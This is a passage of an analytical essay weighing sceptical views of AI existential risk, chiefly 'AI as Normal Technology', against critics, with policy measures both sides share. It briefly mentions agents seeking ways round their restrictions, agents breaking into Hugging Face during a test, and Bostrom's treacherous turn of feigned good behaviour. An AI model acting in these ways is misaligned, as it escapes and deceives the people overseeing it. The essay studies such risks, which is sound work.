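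The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to such calculations in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of runaway AI have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can be sure whether some proposed remedies would reduce the danger or increase it.

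The mugging is a poor comparison with the original example, which counted only people now alive and came out at one in 200. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a one in 200 chance of crashing, and nobody would say they had been tricked by large numbers. Disagreement about p doesn't help the sceptic much either. Someone who can't choose between estimates of 0.01 per cent and 10 per cent, and gives them equal weight, ends up with about 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this average comes almost entirely from the higher estimate, which is the sort of number they don't trust.

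Their point about remedies that might backfire is harder to answer. If the effort on runaway AI has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by a hundredth and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by a hundredth, it cuts the risk by only a five-hundredth on average, and the break-even p rises to 2.5 per cent. This is a stronger objection to restricting who may build powerful models than to studying how existing models behave, because studying them is less likely to do harm.

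### The argument for a head start

MIRI gives a reason to start safety work early even if Brooks was right about the dates. Learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher on why security usually comes late. Researchers have little interest in securing something until they know it can be built, and security costs money without adding anything that customers notice.

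Cryptographers have shown that an early start can work. They began designing codes to resist quantum computers long before anyone could build one that could break existing codes, but they knew what kind of calculation such a machine would be good at. In 2014 nobody knew what an AGI would look like, and someone who had spent ten years working out how to make Cyc safe would have learned little about language models. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention this argument for waiting, but reply that early research might show whole classes of design to be unsafe before companies had invested heavily in them.

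The case for waiting is weaker now that researchers can study agents that already look for ways round the restrictions on them, instead of guessing at a design. Future systems may work differently, but anyone who still wants to wait has to explain why today's agents aren't relevant.

### Whether talk of runaway AI distracts people

Bryson and Kime's worry about distraction has since become a common complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

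Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how great its impact would be.

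The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18 points. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 participants, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

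One result supports the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of comparisons, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment found no such effect, so the drop was probably due to chance, but it is a reason to keep the question open. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

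Participants rated existential and immediate harms as having about the same impact if they happened, even though existential harms included the end of humanity. They may have given high scores to anything serious, or not taken extinction literally. Either way, the ratings are little evidence of how much people would give up to prevent each harm.

A larger limitation is that the experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, whereas critics who complain of distraction are often more concerned about money, laws and experts' time. A minister who worries equally about deepfakes and superintelligence may still have time for a bill on only one of them.

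In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the complaint as a claim about institutions. In their version, talk of existential risk brings in hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

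Swoboda and colleagues judge the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. Executives also dominated policy on tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar harms but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices involve a tradeoff, since cleaning biased material out of training data might help with present harms but do nothing about existential ones.

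They are convincing about causes but less so about California, where legislators had still spent time on a bill that did not become law. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. A better test would measure resources, for example by comparing the hours legislators and regulators spent on bias and fraud before and after existential risk became a popular subject.

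The two camps may have a practical reason to talk about each other's concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, someone who fears runaway AI should want the public to hear more about present harms.

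Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument closer to Bryson and Kime's own. In this argument, AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, malicious or unwise, and we have good reason to reduce those failings anyway, so research into machine takeovers is hardly needed. Swoboda and colleagues object that if every disaster counts as a human failing, the first premise is true but gives no guidance. For example, giving an agent too much freedom is careless, but somebody has to study agents to find out how much is too much. Likewise, Bryson and Kime's auditors can't look for a fault that nobody has described.

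### AI as normal technology

Unlike Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor offer sceptics a detailed programme for dealing with AI's dangers. They call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they also place electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades while people stay in control of it.

Their main reason is the delay between a new method and its widespread use. A hospital can't adopt a better model as soon as someone has trained it. One company's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was less useful to doctors who hadn't yet noticed the infection. Offices are slow to change as well. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.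 Factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to rebuild them around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal in this sense, inequality, job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than machine takeovers. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

They also think that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so email filters, safer browsers and staff training will stop more fraud than a model that refuses requests. Stronger computer security would also obstruct an out-of-control machine. In the earlier example, if effort on misuse also removed half as much of the runaway risk as effort aimed directly at it, the break-even p would double to 1 per cent.

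Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by a machine with the wrong aims a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different because measurement can't show whether it will happen. The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk isn't necessarily small. The 2 per cent for YR4 was four times the break-even figure in the example, and astronomers responded by taking more measurements.

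Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the risk because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and steals them, its owner will switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone lets it run a factory. This argument deals well with a machine that takes orders too literally, but not with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

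Sceptics also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. The July 2026 attack fits poorly with this view because the agents broke into Hugging Face during a developer's own test. Slower adoption of those agents by hospitals and offices would not have protected Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing to limit whatever harm occurs. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for measures that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as export controls, licences and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. If thousands of products depended on one company's model, a flaw in it would affect all of them, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. But they admit the two approaches conflict. Making powerful AI widely available stops a few companies from controlling it and helps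 people defend themselves, but would be disastrous if the AI turned out to be uncontrollable.

In such cases, they advise preferring policies that will do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Most of their proposals pass this test, but they acknowledge that promoting the open release of models does not, because it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. A change of course would have limited effect on models already released, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

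Their 2026 follow-up for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answers a writer who agrees that AI's economic effects have so far been normal, but thinks the dangers from hacking and biological weapons justify restrictions on what companies release. According to Downes, a commentator who disagrees with the essay, it objects that such measures restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. The first objection is much weaker when the harm is one people couldn't recover from.

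Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a serious problem for their programme. In slides prepared for the World Bank, Narayanan judged that the world is "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks, which looks optimistic if governments remain reluctant to invest.

### Critics of the programme

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the forecast on which this reasoning rests. It forecasts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor already say that their case holds however fast AI methods improve. That is plausible for hospitals and offices, but their case, like Brooks's time scales, doesn't cover a company that uses AI for its own research.

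Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, thinks that *AI as Normal Technology* draws the wrong conclusion from slow adoption. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but this doesn't make AI the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. The critic still suspects that the paper's policies are right, arguing that if AI is abnormal, it is especially dangerous to slow down defenders while attackers speed up. So people can agree with many of those policies without accepting that AI is normal.

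*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" was never meant to imply that AI's effects would be easy to predict or adapt to, and that a better title might have been simply "AI as Technology". The legal review site Jotwell praises the label but says the argument doesn't extend to laws about existing harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and job losses. A company therefore can't fairly cite it to oppose such laws.

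According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has also said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The results so far are mixed, as the uneven benchmark scores of Anthropic's newest general model suggest. Agents can now often complete long jobs, but "works out of the box" is vague enough for both sides to claim they were right.

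### Measures that both sides support

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then changes the world within a decade. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups still disagree about how radical the changes will be. The AI-generated abstract on a page that lists the article under Kapoor (2025) gives several measures that they both support:

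- developers should be open about their systems
- independent auditors should check those systems
- governments should become able to track AI progress
- AI should not control critical systems on its own
- nobody should let AI improve itself without monitoring

The last is surprising coming from people who doubt that self-improvement will run away, but monitoring takes few resources and could be vital if they are wrong.

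Independent audits have the widest support, since Bryson and Kime have recommended auditing from the beginning. But supporters may want very different audits. Checking whether a lending program treats women unfairly requires data about loans, while checking whether agents will break out of a test requires access to unreleased models and records of everything the agents did. A law that required "an audit" without specifying which kind could appear to satisfy both sides but fund only one kind of work.

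AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that two former White House advisers, Dean Ball, who worked for President Trump, and Ben Buchanan, who worked for President Biden, argued in the *New York Times* in May 2026 that catastrophic AI risks should unite left and right. They called for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models and tighter controls on exports of AI chips. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the audits, but they count export controls among the nonproliferation measures that make the world less resilient.

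Both sides can also support incident reporting, because it shows whether people misuse AI and whether AI misbehaves on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor list it with early warning systems and whistleblower protection as measures that help whatever AI turns out to be. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some incidents and allows European regulators to share what they learn with American ones. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the duty has important gaps. After the attack on Hugging Face, it urges regulators to interpret the law according to its purpose, so that similar incidents don't go unreported. It also says that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

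Developer liability appeals to sceptics for a different reason. Bryson wants companies to answer for what their machines do, and a company that must pay for damage has reason to prevent it, whether a careless customer or a badly chosen objective caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than trying to assess every risk in advance, but they warn that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

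Liability gives a company too little reason to guard against the largest risks. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has a financial reason to take only as much care as it would to avoid $100 billion of damage. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could cover the rest. In the runaway scenario there might be nobody left to sue, so anyone who takes that scenario seriously needs the audits to happen before the harm.
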